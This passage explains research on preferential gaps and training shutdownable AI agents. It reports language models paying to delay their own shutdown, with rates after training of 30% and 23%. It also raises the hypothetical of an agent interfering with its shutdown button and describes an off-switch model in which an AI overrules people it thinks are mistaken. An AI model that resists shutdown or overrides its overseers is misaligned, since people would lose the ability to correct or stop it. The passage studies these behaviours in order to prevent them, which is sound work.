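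This reply doesn't cover an agent that can't plan but whose designer can. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a training process might shape an agent's preferences in advance, based on all the offers it will probably face. Thornley concedes that training could make gaps in preferences hard to preserve, but argues that filling them doesn't always help even a short-sighted agent. Suppose such an agent chooses between jobs L and C. Half the time, choosing C would have led to a later offer of L+, so choosing L is a mistake. The other half of the time, choosing L would have led to an offer of an improved C, so choosing C is a mistake. The agent makes a mistake half the time however often it chooses each job, and a fixed preference between them wouldn't change that.

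If the first situation arises 60% of the time, a fixed preference for C reduces the rate of mistakes to 40%. So an agent that can't plan is under pressure to fill gaps in its preferences when its environment rewards one way of filling them more than another. Designers who want gaps would have to reward the agent for keeping them.

### Whether the gaps last

In 2023, the decision theorist Sami Petersen gave a more general reply to Wentworth and Lorell. Petersen's choice rule combines Bradley's Strong Maximality with a requirement that the agent follow a plan only if no plan it could have followed earlier was better. Petersen proved that an agent with this rule never ends up with a plan that is worse than another it could have chosen, given what it knew. The proof covers uncertain outcomes and holds regardless of how many choices the agent faces.

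Wentworth doubted that this preserves gaps in any useful sense. An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it seems to behave from then on as if its preferences were complete. The pizza example supports him. An agent that gave David's utility twice the weight of John's would be indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni and would prefer both to mushroom, so it would willingly follow the plan in the last row of the table. More generally, when an agent can randomise and no available plan is better for one member without being worse for another, its plan is the best one under some fixed set of weights.

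Petersen answered that an agent can follow one plan without committing to the same ranking next time. If it chooses C from the jobs L, L+ and C today, it might choose L+ from the same jobs tomorrow. An observer who concluded that the agent was indifferent between C and L+ would wrongly predict that it would always choose an improved version of C over L+.

Options that the agent hasn't foreseen can reduce its freedom. If it turned down L+ for C and is then unexpectedly offered L, Petersen's rule may require it to keep C. Petersen proved that this effect is limited when the options fall into separate classes and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. In such cases, some choices between the best options of different classes always remain open. The jobs don't meet this condition, because a sufficiently well-paid lawyer's job is comparable with both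 C and L, although C and L aren't comparable with each other. Thornley's proposal for shutdown does meet it, since it sorts an agent's possible futures by how long they last.

Another critic raised a problem for that proposal. Suppose an agent has L and can swap it for C, then swap C for L+. The agent must make the first swap, because keeping L is worse than ending up with L+. If L and L+ are futures in which the shutdown button is unpressed, and C is one in which it is pressed, the agent would have to interfere with the button to keep the better future available. Petersen replied that the agent may still end up with C or L+ and has no reason to make one more likely than the other. That answers the claim that the agent's gap has closed, but an agent can keep a gap between its final outcomes and still do dangerous things along the way. Petersen agrees that an agent needs more than gaps to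 be safe to shut down.

### Gaps between futures of different lengths

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown. For example, an agent working on a report should prefer a good report to a bad one if it would be shut down at the same time either way. If the shutdown times differ, it should have no preference, whichever report comes with the later shutdown.

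The agent's lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths must be a preferential gap rather than indifference. If it were indifferent between every two such trajectories, it would be indifferent between a late shutdown and an early one with a good report, and between the same late shutdown and an early one with a bad report. By transitivity, it would then be indifferent between the early shutdown with the good report and the one with the bad report.

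Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent will never pay to change its chances of shutdown at different times. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, compare a version of this attitude to how you might act if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment. Their tests include a model that has to write a speech for a mayor:

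| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Act to make late shutdown more likely | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximised its expected score would act to delay shutdown. The model Thornley wants would not try to change when shutdown is likely to come, because doing so would lower its score for any given shutdown time.

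### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to produce this pattern. The agent faces the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. On attempt *i*, its reward is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × (*c*/*m*)

where *c* is its score, *m* is the highest score available for the length it chose, *a* is the number of times it has already chosen that length, *k* is the number of lengths available and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one on its first two attempts. On the third attempt, a perfect score earns 0.9 if it chooses the long trajectory again and about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. Since the agent can't remember which it chose before, it does best by choosing each length at random with equal probability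 and then scoring as highly as it can.

Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference as choosing at random, which doesn't distinguish a preference gap from indifference. But the reward divides each score by the best score available for that trajectory length, so it favours choosing short and long trajectories equally often, however much better the long one becomes. An agent that fully learned to choose this way would therefore have preference gaps.

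They first trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids, then tested them on 200 new grids. Each grid contained a button that delayed shutdown, so an agent could choose between a shorter and a longer run. The researchers measured "neutrality", which is 1 when an agent chooses evenly between the two lengths and 0 when it always chooses the same one, and "usefulness", the share of the available coins that the agent collected given the length it chose. Two standard training methods produced agents with neutrality of 0 and usefulness of 0.67 and 0.64. With the new reward, neutrality rose to 0.75 and 0.77, and usefulness rose to 0.74 for both. The researchers suspect that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

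The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 prompts, each offering a better and a worse result for both a short and a long trajectory. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about new kinds of task and on another 500, like the one about the mayor's speech, that differed from anything in training.

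| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Both models almost always chose the better of two results with the same length, so their choices hadn't become random. The results for paying to delay shutdown are more impressive, because the training prompts contained no such choices. But an agent of the sort Thornley describes would never pay, and these models did so with probabilities of 30% and 23%. Control tests also revealed a side effect in Llama. Qwen favoured changing the chances of shutdown when doing so raised its score at every length, as it should, but Llama became reluctant to change them even then.

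Thorstad argues that such agents carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button to delay shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. A neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent always presses it and collects 4. Both agents count as perfectly useful on Cullen and colleagues' measure. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average only 51.

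The loss arises when the agent can choose how long to keep running, which is the power that Thornley's proposal is meant to make safe. When people control the shutdown time, the agent can still do its best with whatever time it gets. Thornley argues that this leaves it useful in the everyday sense, which Cullen and colleagues accept is different from what they measure. The researchers plan to test this claim.

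### Looking for gaps in language models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models' decisions satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. In several model families, models that reason before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that don't. Steering a model towards an emotion such as fear lowered its score slightly.

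Tak and colleagues also asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. It switched sharply to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. A gap in its preferences would appear as a range of sums over which a small improvement made little difference. However, these options differed only in amounts of money and known probabilities, and even people rarely report gaps in such cases. When offered a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, the model strongly favoured the known odds. A cautious rule for choosing between options that one can't rank would produce the same behaviour, so this result is compatible with a gap.

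A single forced choice can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, in a model or in a person. If a model chooses each of two jobs equally often, a researcher who fits a single utility function to its answers will assign the jobs equal utilities, and so will record indifference even if the model has a gap.

Sweetening one option can rule out stable indifference, but it doesn't establish a gap in the model's preferences, because the model might use a different complete ranking each time it answers. If it drew a weight on pay at random from 0.3 to 0.7 each time, it would always choose L+ (the lawyer's job with a raise) over L, and would choose L over C half the time. It would choose L+ over C about 64% of the time if the raise were one point, but only about 52% of the time if the raise were a tenth of a point, so a small raise would barely change how often it chose the lawyer's job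 over C.

Larger menus could help here, just as they can help distinguish gaps from vague preferences. If a model often chose the teaching job when C and L were also available, shifting weights would not explain its choices, because teaching isn't the best of the three at any of these weights. Researchers could also let models decline to choose for a small penalty, as experimenters have done with people. Without a penalty, a model that answered "I can't rank these" might only be repeating something from its training data.

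### Forced comparisons in training data

Forced choices also affect how AI systems learn what people want. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two model-written answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues object that people usually have no way to say they can't compare the answers. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that assumes complete preferences will then treat this person as less than fully rational.

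This mistake could affect whether an AI system lets people shut it down. In an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a system lets a person switch it off because the person knows better than the system what they want. The system has less reason to defer if it thinks the person makes mistakes and is confident that it already knows their preferences. If it treats gaps in a person's preferences as mistakes, it may therefore overrule them when it should let them decide. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such a system must allow for incomplete preferences in the people it learns from. If the system tried only to satisfy those preferences, its own goals would also have gaps, unless it filled them in ways the people had not.
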